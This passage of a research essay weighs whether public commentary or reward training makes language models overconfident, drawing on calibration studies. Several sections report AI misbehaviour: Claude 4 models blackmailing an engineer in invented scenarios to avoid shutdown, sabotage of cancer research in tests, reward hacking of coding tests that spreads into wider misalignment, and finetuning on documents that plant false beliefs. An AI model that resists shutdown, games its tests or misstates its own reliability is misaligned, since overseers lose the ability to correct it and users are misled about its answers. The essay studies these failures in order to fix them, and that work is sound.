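where $g$ is a scale that it has learned from how people and assistants talk. Imagine three equally large groups of questions, on which the model is right 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, and suppose that $s$ tracks this exactly. If the model stated 90%, 60% and 30%, its calibration error would be zero and its AUROC 0.78. If its scale turned those values into 100%, 95% and 90%, the AUROC would still be 0.78, because the order is the same. But the average confidence would be 95% and the accuracy 60%, a calibration error of 0.35. A user would see a model that is always sure, although its numbers still separated the questions as well as before.

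*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence. Relabelling the numbers without reversing their order cut the errors to between 0.005 and 0.032. But low error doesn't always mean the ratings are informative. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, the corrected ratings had a low error partly because they stayed close to the model's average accuracy. They separated right answers from wrong ones only about half as well as agreement among sampled answers did.

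Training can also change how a model uses the confidence scale. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained Llama 3 8B to state calibrated confidence, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 52 points to about 5. The training mainly sharpened the late step that turns the model's internal state into a stated number, rather than lowering every number. Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that matched how many of its ten sampled answers had been right. In an exploratory run, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.554 to 0.774, but its accuracy fell by 7.5 points and it used only two values, 5% and 95%. The AUROC of a copy trained on the same numbers in shuffled order stayed at chance.

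An earlier, preregistered version of Cacioli's experiment failed because it left out questions that the model usually got wrong. Nearly every training example therefore showed high confidence, and the model learned to say 95% whatever the question. To learn when to express low confidence, a model needs examples of it on questions the model can't answer. Commentary about overconfident chatbots mostly doesn't include examples of low confidence or identify the questions a model can't answer.

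If commentary affects confidence in single answers, it most likely does so by changing how a model converts its signal of confidence into a number. A model that had learned that chatbots always sound sure might give a higher number for the same signal. This makes the strong version of the hypothesis testable. After training on such commentary, a model's average stated confidence and calibration error should change while its AUROC stays about the same, unless the model gives so many answers the same number that their ranking is lost.

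## The competing explanation: training that rewards confident answers

Commentary is only one possible reason a model might give too high a number for its confidence. Developers also test and train their models in ways that favour confident answers, which could produce the overconfidence people complain about even without any influence from commentary. As an explanation of how models behave, this has considerably better evidence than commentary does, but the evidence that it affects how they describe themselves is much weaker.

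### Errors from a clean corpus

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that a base model would make false statements even if its training text contained none. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't read. But a base model learns to imitate its training text, which contains many sentences that give an obscure person's exact birthday. If the model writes such sentences about people whose birthdays it hasn't read, it will nearly always get the date wrong.

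How often this happens depends on how many facts appear only once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of such facts to gauge how much the corpus has left out. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Their more general result links writing to judging. Suppose a test mixes equal numbers of true statements and random errors, and counts the model as accepting a statement if it assigns it more than a certain probability. Then

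$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2e - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of errors in what the model writes, $e$ is the share of test statements it misjudges, $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and wrong statements, and $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration. Each right birthday has 364 wrong alternatives, so the second term is about 0.003. A model that misjudges 20% of the statements and has a $\delta$ of 0.01 (invented figures) would write errors at least 39% of the time.

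Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* explains why with a similar argument about whole answers. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, lowering that confidence would help it predict its training text, and training will probably make such an easy improvement.

A base model can therefore be well calibrated and still often wrong. It may write a birthday that it assigned a probability of one in 365, and the reader, who sees only the date, will take it for a confident claim. This explains many false answers without relying on the influence of text about AI, but it doesn't explain false certainty in the model's probabilities.

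### When guessing pays

Post-training could in principle teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do this, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention.

Take the obscure mayor's birth year again, and suppose the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, the average score for answering is

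$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times \lambda,$$

and the score for abstaining is zero.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.30 | Guess |
| 0.25 | +0.125 | Guess |
| 1 | −0.40 | Abstain |
| 3 | −1.80 | Abstain |
| 9 | −6.00 | Abstain |

Guessing and abstaining have the same expected score when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.43. With no penalty, guessing has the higher expected score, however small the chance of being right. On 100 such questions, a model that always guessed would score about 30% and an honest model that abstained would score zero, so the honest model would place lower in a public ranking.

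Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rate an abstention below a fair answer that contains a fabrication. They propose that tests should state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake, which makes answering worthwhile only above that threshold. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for 90%. (The paper gives 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

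Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives. They did not compare a model trained on tests that penalise wrong answers with one trained on ordinary tests. Still, their account fits Wang and colleagues' finding that models kept answering nearly every question when the prompt announced heavy penalties. A model that learned to guess in training may well keep guessing when a prompt changes the scoring rules.

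The scoring is a better explanation for why models answer too often than for why they sound so sure. A test that checks only the final answer would give "probably Malabo" the same score as "Malabo". Training on people's preferences is the more likely cause of the confident tone.

### What raters and reward models prefer

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a separate reward model learns to predict which reply they will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the chatbot on these comparisons without a reward model.

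In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had an open reward model score the openings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones ("I'm certain it's") 0.82 and hedged ones ("I think it's") −1.86. The human comparisons used to train the reward model showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones, and emphatic phrases appeared in 2.95% of the rejected texts and 2.72% of the preferred ones, so the raters slightly favored plain statements over both.

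A chatbot that simply stops hedging may strike most users as certain. Zhou and colleagues showed people the openings of a fictional AI's answers to hard trivia questions. People chose to rely on plainly worded answers about 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones.

The bias persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every reward model tested scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

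Numerical confidence scores have a similar effect. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took two copies of the same answer and attached a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, even when the answer was the worse one in its original pair.

Leng and colleagues also trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with such a reward. These versions had previously been fine-tuned only on example conversations. Ordinary RLHF generally raised their accuracy but worsened the calibration of their stated confidence. Models were better calibrated when the researchers first corrected the reward model's bias toward high stated confidence. The pretraining corpus was the same in each comparison, so differences in AI commentary can't explain the result.

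Commentary could still influence models indirectly, because a reward model is a finetuned language model and some of what it rewards may come from pretraining. The raters' mild dislike of hedges is a simpler explanation for why it scores confident answers higher.

Not every kind of reward suppresses doubt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training models to reason at length leads them to express uncertainty and backtrack, which other models rarely do. However, they do this in their reasoning, and users often see only the answer.

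### When in training the overconfidence appears

The best-known case is GPT-4. OpenAI's 2023 announcement, *GPT-4*, describes the base model as "highly calibrated" and says that post-training reduced its calibration. The same post-training made the model more truthful in one respect, because it became much better at rejecting common misconceptions.

According to OpenAI, the vast majority of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so the data can have included very little, if any, text about ChatGPT's false confidence. Older text about machines, including plenty about HAL 9000, was available, but most of the complaints central to the commentary hypothesis were not.

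As for more recent models, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured confidence in several ways in their six pairs of base and post-trained models. These are the average calibration errors across the six:

| How they measured confidence | Base | Post-trained, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if an answer is right | 0.10 | 0.29 |
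| A stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

On every measure, the error is larger after post-training, by 0.16 to 0.22. But the base models' stated confidence was already inaccurate, and post-training can't have caused that. Pretraining text might have, since people seldom write "I am 20% sure". The test may also have contributed, because base models are bad at following instructions and it was demanding, asking about all four options for each question. Pretraining text may therefore have some influence on stated confidence, but the result doesn't show that the text was about AI.

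Post-trained models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the user supplied the same answer. The average gap was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the measure, and GPT-5.2 showed a gap too. This fits poorly with the idea that models treat commentary as a warning, because a model that had learned to distrust chatbots should presumably be less confident in a chatbot's answer.

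Comparing the stages of post-training gives a rough test of the idea that commentary has no effect until the model learns to speak as an AI. Supervised finetuning, in which the model imitates example conversations, already teaches it to reply as an assistant. If that is enough for commentary to take effect, overconfidence should appear at this stage, before preference training.

Three comparisons suggest that overconfidence mostly appears during preference training, after supervised finetuning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* followed one Mistral model through training, measuring its confidence by how often 50 sampled answers agreed in meaning. The model was fairly well calibrated both before and after supervised finetuning, but much worse after DPO. Leng and colleagues found that models with only supervised finetuning stated a wide range of confidence scores, while versions trained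 on preferences mostly chose high ones. In the GPT-3 family, Zhou and colleagues found that the base and supervised versions used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the versions trained with RLHF used more emphatic phrases than hedges.

These comparisons involve few models, all of them old or small. Preference training may also strengthen the model's picture of itself as an AI, in which case both causes would act at the same time. But the reward explanation predicted this timing, while the commentary hypothesis can explain it only with an extra assumption.

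Base models also make confident mistakes, so post-training is not the only cause. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) checked which trivia questions a model could answer consistently, then looked for prompts that made it get those questions wrong. High-certainty errors on questions the model could answer occurred at rates of 9% to 43%, in both base and post-trained models. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the base version of Llama 2 was well calibrated on individual wordings of a question, while the chat version was more sensitive to the wording. Post-training therefore seems to make confidence less stable.

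### A failed attempt to damage calibration

If rewards cause overconfidence, a deliberately bad reward should produce it. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this on Qwen3-8B. The model earned a point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost a point for contradicting it, and earned up to half a point more for language that expressed certainty. Sahoo trained a second copy on ordinary trivia with correct answers.

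Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. On 1,000 exam questions, the expected calibration error was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the copy trained on trivia and 0.103 for the sycophantic one. The sycophantic model's error was not significantly different from the original's (p = 0.38) or the trivia copy's (p = 0.41).

The result is weak evidence against the reward explanation. The confidence intervals were too wide to rule out a modest effect, and the model was resistant to the training. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, which suggests that the supposed base model had already had some post-training. More importantly, Sahoo rewarded confident language but measured confidence from token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, so the model may have learned to sound surer without any change in those probabilities.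 Still, the experiment is a useful check on the assumption that any reward for pleasing people will ruin calibration.

### Disclaimers that return to the corpus

Rewards for confident answers don't explain why chatbots readily admit that they make mistakes. Developers often train models directly to admit this, using example conversations in which the assistant says that it may be wrong and that the user should check important facts. The model learns to say the same when the subject comes up.

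Once users post such replies online, the next model is pretrained on them, and its base version may give the disclaimer before its own developer has fine-tuned it.

Some invented numbers show what this does to an experiment. Suppose that AIs in human-written text admit to possible mistakes 5% of the time, and that a first chatbot, after post-training, does so 80% of the time. A later corpus draws half its examples of AI speech from people and half from that chatbot. A base model that matched the corpus would give the disclaimer at a rate of

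$$0.5 \times 5\% + 0.5 \times 80\% = 42.5\%.$$

If its developer then trains it from 42.5% up to 80%, a researcher who compares the two versions will attribute 37.5 points to post-training and 42.5 to the corpus. But 37.5 of those 42.5 points also came from a developer's training, one generation earlier. The comparison correctly measures what the latest round of post-training added, and badly underestimates how much of the habit began with post-training.

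Some developers put instruction data into midtraining, which makes the two explanations even harder to separate. A base model that calls itself fallible could have learned this from a newspaper, an old transcript or its own developer's data.

Older corpora partly solve this problem. Tice and colleagues' pretraining text predates 2023, so almost none of it can come from ChatGPT's users. If models trained on such text described AI as overconfident before any post-training, the description would have to come from what people wrote about earlier machines. If only models trained on newer text did so, the cause could be newer journalism or disclaimers that models wrote and that later entered the training data. Telling those two apart would require removing one from the training text and keeping the other.

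### What each explanation predicts

Both explanations predict that the finished chatbot will sound sure and admit in general terms that it can be wrong. Their predictions differ when researchers change one stage of training or examine the model before training is finished.

| Test | If commentary is the cause | If rewards are the cause | Checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a base model to write as an AI and as a human expert | It sounds surer as an AI | The label "AI" makes little difference | No |
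| Follow a model through post-training | Overconfidence appears once it speaks as an AI | Overconfidence appears once training rewards its replies | Partly, and the results favour rewards |
| Keep the corpus and change the reward | Confidence changes little | Confidence changes | Yes, in two small models, and the results favour rewards |
| Remove text about AI and keep the post-training | Confidence changes | Confidence changes little | Only for harmful choices |
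| Ask the model about its own reliability | It repeats what the public says about chatbots | It repeats what its developer trained it to say | Not in a way that separates the two |

The first test in the table needs no new training and would show whether base models stay well calibrated when the prompt states that an AI is answering.

Filtering text about AI out of the training data is the most direct test of the commentary hypothesis. Nobody has reported whether the filtered models in Tice and colleagues' study were less sure of their answers than the unfiltered ones, but anyone with access to those models could check with an ordinary calibration test. A difference would need careful interpretation, because the filter also removed much other text.

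It is harder to identify a single cause for how models describe themselves. Raters who dislike a hedged answer like "I think it's Malabo" may well like a modest answer to "Are you always right?", so the weak link that Contreras found between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour fits either explanation.

A model's false statements about itself could help distinguish the two explanations. Developers have no reason to train a model to make such statements, but public text contains many of them. For example, the claim that AI doesn't adjust its confidence after doing badly was wrong for both Claude models in Cash and colleagues' trivia game. If a model's estimates improve after a quiz but it says they don't, the claim more likely came from public text, unless the model learned it from another chatbot's replies.

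The two causes may reinforce each other. In Hahm and colleagues' experiments, training a model on one trait brought out another that its training data only described, and rewarding a confident tone might similarly bring out traits described in commentary about AI. To test this, researchers would need four models, with and without commentary in the corpus, and with and without a reward for confidence. If commentary made a difference only in the models that also had the reward, neither cause would be enough by itself, and an experiment that varied just one of them could miss the effect.

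## Changing the text a model learns from

A developer can try to improve how a model handles uncertainty without first working out how much of the problem comes from commentary and how much from rewards. Four possible remedies change the text the model learns from, and a fifth trains its expressions of confidence directly. Researchers seem to have tested only the fifth on uncertainty itself.

| Remedy | Intended effect | Main cost |
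|---|---|---|
| Remove commentary | The model doesn't learn that AIs bluff | A new pretraining run and the loss of much unrelated text |
| Add a counterweight | Accounts of careful AIs outweigh the complaints | Generating the documents, and possibly some loss of ability |
| Label the text | The model learns from the text without imitating it | Labelling the corpus, and often a new pretraining run |
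| Finetune on synthetic documents | The model comes to believe what the documents describe | Up to hundreds of millions of tokens, but no new pretraining |
| Train calibration directly | The model's words match its accuracy or its consistency | Many sampled answers to each training question |

### Removing text and adding it

Filtering out text about AI lowered the rate of harmful choices in Tice and colleagues' base models by 14 to 18 points, while adding positive documents lowered it by more than 30. Filtering looks even less promising for uncertainty, because a filter that removed complaints about bluffing chatbots would also remove careful measurements of how often models are wrong, which are useful training data. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models' answers about AI in general predicted the models' accuracy in different subjects almost as well as their answers about themselves did.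 A model trained without such text might be worse at predicting where it is likely to fail.

It is less clear when developers should add documents to offset this commentary. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to revert to behaviour from pretraining when developers train them further, which is a reason to change the text early. But in their base models, documents had the largest effect when added near the end of training. Testing late additions also takes much less training, because the developer can reuse an existing model.

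### Disclaimers and labels

Another option is to leave the complaints in the corpus and mark them, but disclaimers, the most obvious kind of mark, mostly fail. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) finetuned models on documents containing false claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, with strongly worded notes before and after each document saying that the story was untrue. The resulting model treated the Sheeran story as fiction in 22% of its answers, the same share as a model trained without the notes. Penman also describes work by Mayne and others (2026), in which a model trained on examples of misbehaviour labelled "forbidden" misbehaved nearly as often as one trained on the same examples without the label. Adding a note to an old article to say that it describes the chatbots of 2023 would therefore probably have little effect.

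Penman instead changes the training process with Goggles, a small additional network that edits the gradients as the model learns from a document. Models trained this way on documents without notes learned the content but identified it as fictional about 91% of the time. With notes alone, the figure was about 9%. Building the network took roughly 190 hours of GPU time for one model with 8 billion parameters. A second version taught the model to attribute the documents to an AI safety evaluation, so it seems feasible to teach a model that documents describe earlier chatbots.

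Labels can work better when a model learns from differently labelled texts throughout pretraining, and the developer then chooses a label when using the model. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, build on a 2023 study that tagged stretches of text as good or bad. Without a label, a model has to guess what kind of text it is continuing. Its prediction is then an average over the possible kinds, weighted by how likely it considers each one. Suppose that a bluffing chatbot would give the obscure mayor's birth year without a hedge 90% of the time and a careful reference work would do so 40% of the time. If the model considers the two equally likely, the probability that it leaves out the hedge is

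$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.65.$$

A label that specifies the reference work removes the guess and lowers the figure to 0.4. (These numbers are invented.)

Castillo and colleagues replaced the two tags with 844 features of meaning, which reach the model through a separate channel that the text cannot alter. Their 3-billion-parameter model responded more strongly to this steering than comparable open models did to prompts. It also resisted prompts designed to counteract the steering.

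Confidence would be awkward to label in this way. A program can recognise a confident tone, but it would have to check the facts to tell whether the confidence is justified. A developer who labelled only the tone and then switched it off would get a model that hedged everything, even well-known facts such as the capital of France.

### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

Anthropic has used synthetic document finetuning (further training on machine-written documents in the style of pretraining text) to change the character of its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in invented scenarios to avoid being shut down.

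Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Anthropic might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, some other part of training might have generalised badly, or safety training might have left a gap in which Claude fell back on its pretraining prior (what it had learned to expect of an AI before post-training). They think the gap is largely responsible. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while in the scenarios the model acted on its own and used tools. On their account, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do.

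In a test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". This suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour to the Claude character in particular. The test doesn't show where the bad behaviour came from, and the model still misbehaved fairly often when it was called Claude.

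Researchers could easily run a similar test for uncertainty by asking a model the same factual questions under its own name and under an invented one, then comparing its stated confidence. If pretraining leads the model to portray chatbots as overconfident, its stated confidence should be higher under the invented name.

To test the prior more directly, Kutasov and colleagues finetuned a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were clearly fictional and did not focus on blackmail. The researchers then gave this model and a comparison model, which had not been trained on the stories, the same short training on ordinary chats. The stories significantly reduced misbehaviour in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing a colleague for a crime.

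Training on a larger set of documents lowered the blackmail rate more, from 65% to 19%. The set combined stories with articles, podcast transcripts and other texts about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to think and behave. In a separate comparison, the rate kept falling as the amount of text about the constitution grew to 350 million tokens, so 19% may not be the lowest rate this training can reach.

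These results are good evidence that documents can change behaviour they don't describe, but weaker evidence about why. The comparison models had no extra documents, and OpenAI found that documents about badly behaved AIs sometimes improved a model as much as documents about good ones. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure what the stories need to contain. They wrote many of the stories to show AIs with good "mental health", such as an ability to handle self-criticism, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

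### Persistence through reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues then gave four versions of a smaller Claude model the same reinforcement learning. Only three had learned from documents about the constitution. All four improved, and those three kept their advantage throughout.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported nearly the opposite result. The effects of its documents mostly disappeared after reinforcement learning. The two companies used different documents and also different later training. Anthropic's exercises rewarded harmless behaviour, which its documents also encouraged, while OpenAI trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning, which did not reinforce what its documents encouraged. Rewards can also produce good behaviour without special documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded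 beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements well beyond the areas they had trained.

Later training may counteract what a model learns about uncertainty from documents about careful AIs. If most tests score a guess above "I don't know", that training will reward the model for guessing. Anthropic's result doesn't show that the documents' effect would last through such training.

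### Why documents taught facts better than chats

Kutasov and colleagues also compared training on documents with training on conversations that had the same content. They turned each document into a chat in which a user asks about the assistant's values or beliefs and the assistant replies with the information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and gave fewer invented details about it. On open-ended questions, which depend more on behaviour, they did only slightly better.

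Their explanation, which they haven't tested, is that a model learns most of its facts from documents in pretraining and learns how to use those facts from chats. If a chat shows the assistant stating something the model has never encountered, the model could learn that the statement is true. But it could also learn that the assistant makes things up when answering questions of this type.

Other work on hallucination fits this explanation. Newman (2025) found that finetuning a model on verified facts reduced hallucination less than finetuning it on text it had generated and judged to be true. Even true statements can train a model to make unfounded claims if it has no basis for judging them true.

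The same problem could arise if a developer trained a chatbot to say "I am well calibrated". The model has no record of its past accuracy, so it would be making a confident claim that it has no evidence for. Training it to do this in thousands of chats might encourage it to make other confident claims without evidence.

Training on documents also has a weakness. After training, Kutasov and colleagues' models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked "what do you think", and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. The models had apparently learned facts about Claude without fully taking them as facts about themselves. Documents about AI assistants in general might have even less effect on how a model describes itself.

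### How deeply an implanted belief holds

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models believe such documents or merely repeat them. For each of 24 false claims, the researchers described in detail a world in which the claim was true and had a language model write 40,000 varied documents based on it. They then finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

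One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The finetuned model applied the false temperature in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. Most of the implanted beliefs also survived four rounds of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. They weakened only slightly when the prompt included a warning that the model's recent training had been false. In a Qwen model, longer reasoning made almost no difference. The models often abandoned beliefs that came only from a prompt when challenged in the same ways.

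Training was less reliable at instilling claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The claim "This model is well calibrated" doesn't contradict basic science, so training a model on documents that assert it could probably make the model believe it, whether or not it was true. The model might then defend the claim to a user who had just caught it in a confident mistake.

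A model may also hold a belief that doesn't affect its behaviour. *Believe It or Not* found effects on practical tasks, but *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* did not. In the second study, documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's attitude when someone asked about those subjects directly, but didn't change what it did in other tasks. The choice of tasks may explain the difference. Writing a cake recipe requires choosing a temperature, but a model can name the capital of Equatorial Guinea without using any belief about its own reliability.

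### When later training exposes the old association

*Shallow Beliefs* describes a more serious failure involving reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test to earn a reward without doing the task. Models that learn to do this often become misaligned in other ways. Telling the model in a training prompt that the hacking is acceptable can prevent this wider misalignment, and the researchers hoped that training it beforehand on documents with the same message would also prevent it.

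Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. It then learned to hack flawed coding tests and became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents. The prompt, unlike the documents, prevented the misalignment.

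Documents worked much better when they created an association that the model didn't already have. A second set described reward hackers as preferring to judge actions by their consequences. After the same training in hacking, the model gave reasons based on consequences significantly more often. Neither the documents nor the hacking training had this effect alone.

Years of public complaints have presumably taught models to associate chatbots with false certainty. If so, text meant to counter that association has to override it. Such text could teach a model to say that AI assistants are careful while leaving the old association in place, and later training that rewards a confident tone could then bring out the rest of the overconfident character. A new, specific association, such as one between a particular model's name and the habit of checking references, may be easier to teach. This is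 an inference from one model and one bad habit, and the documents were probably few compared with what Anthropic uses to train Claude on its constitution.

### What a counterweight should contain

In Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic also asks Claude to see itself as a new kind of entity, which can differ from humans, from the AIs in stories and from earlier Claude models. A model that fully absorbed this view of itself would have a reason not to assume that an old complaint about chatbots applied to it. However, Kutasov and colleagues reported no calibration scores, so their results don't show whether documents about the constitution improve calibration.

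A standard is also different from a description of performance. Kutasov and colleagues tried some documents describing what Anthropic wants Claude to be like and others describing what Claude is like in practice. The statement "Anthropic wants Claude to be calibrated" is true however the model turns out, but a developer shouldn't write "Claude is calibrated" without having measured it, because it might be false.

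Descriptions of performance should therefore be real, specific and dated. For example, a document could report that in late 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right on a test of factual recall, and that when it didn't know the answer, it guessed more often than it abstained. A later model can learn about AI from this without the document implying that every AI will always perform this way. Since notes around a document have so little effect, the date and the model's name probably belong in the same sentence as the result.

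In its recipe, Anthropic, by contrast, tells the model that writes the documents to leave out dates, authors' names and most facts about the outside world, because invented details could contradict what Claude already knows or teach it to hallucinate. That is sensible for invented documents, but text added to offset public commentary about reliability would have to draw on published measurements, and someone would have to keep it up to date.

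Stories can show what a careful answer looks like. For example, a story could have a local historian ask an assistant about the obscure mayor. The assistant gives the name of the town and its main industry from memory. It looks up the mayor's birth year in a parish register and cites the register. It finds no record of the mayor's death and says so without guessing. The story could also explain the assistant's reasons, for instance that a wrong year would end up on a plaque.

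Including the reasons for good behaviour in the training text seems to matter. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant didn't take an unethical option, misbehaviour in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's replies also discussed its values, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. Three million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advised users on their own dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of near copies of the test. In one of those conversations, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to affect without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure because it doesn't know how that grid works, then offers what useful advice it can.

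The documents should include many cases where the AI is confident and correct. If every AI in them hesitates, a model may learn to hesitate about everything. The questions and tasks the AI can't handle should be varied and realistic, such as obscure dates and long software tasks, which models do fail at. No document can identify which individual facts a particular model has failed to learn.

A document written before training also cannot report how the finished model performs, but a developer could supply a record of its performance in the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to teach models to accept facts supplied in a prompt by finetuning them on documents whose central fact also appeared in a prompt. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the models still abandoned the belief when someone argued against it over several turns.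 That weakness might be tolerable for a record of reliability, since a user who argues that the model is wrong is sometimes right.

### The danger of claiming calibration without having it

Suppose the documents change only how a model describes its own reliability. Before training, it states 90% confidence in its answers, is right 60% of the time, and describes itself as often overconfident. After training, its stated confidence and accuracy are unchanged, so its calibration error is still 0.3, but it now describes its confidence as reliable. The trained model is more dangerous because users have less reason to check its answers.

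Several results make this outcome plausible. Sheshadri and colleagues found that descriptions were especially effective at changing what a model admits about itself, and in *Shallow Beliefs* the model's stated views improved while its later behaviour got worse. In each case, a developer who tested the documents by asking the model about its calibration would conclude that they had worked.

Researchers can guard against this by measuring both the model's answers and its self-description before and after training on the documents. If only the self-description improves, the documents have made the model worse. This is less likely with documents that praise the effort to be calibrated and report real failures than with documents that say the effort has succeeded.

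### Training calibration directly

Direct training starts from the model's own answers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and measured how far they agreed. They then added a matching hedge to each answer, such as "possible" for agreement between 40% and 55% or "very likely" for agreement between 80% and 90%, and finetuned the model on the results. They scored a response by

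$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |D_i - C_i|,$$

where $n$ is the number of claims in the response, $D_i$ is how certain claim $i$ sounds and $C_i$ is the share of sampled answers that don't contradict it. If half the samples agree that the mayor was born in 1842, "It was 1842" scores 0.5, and "It is possible that it was 1842" scores close to 1.

The score is averaged across levels of confidence, and 0.5 means that the model's wording is unrelated to its consistency. OLMo 2 13B scored 0.52 before finetuning, 0.58 when asked to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after finetuning. The gain carried over to two other sets of factual questions (0.76 and 0.77), and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. On a single GPU, preparing the data took 15 hours and finetuning a model took about two and a half hours.

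A good prompt can achieve part of this without any training. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) prompted models to reflect on their confidence and express it in words, which improved the match between the models' wording and their own uncertainty by up to 61%. They also found that methods for matching confidence to accuracy could make this match worse.

The two goals conflict when a model is consistently wrong. If it gives the same false birth year ten times out of ten, saying it is certain is faithful but not calibrated. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, aimed for calibration. They measured the model's consistency across repeated answers, then replaced each level of consistency with the model's accuracy at that level. If answers with 90% agreement were right 60% of the time,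 the model learned to say 60%. Leaving out this step raised the calibration error by 0.27 on average and left the AUROC about the same. The model's consistency already separated right answers from wrong ones, but the model needed outside information about accuracy to state the right confidence levels.

The table gives their results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on the first three kinds of question together.

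| Questions | Error before | Error after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| School mathematics | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Trivia | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Common misconceptions (new) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Medicine (new) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Law (new) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The gains on familiar kinds of question are far larger than one would expect from the research on documents. They shrink on new subjects, and the calibration error for common misconceptions rose. Accuracy stayed about the same.

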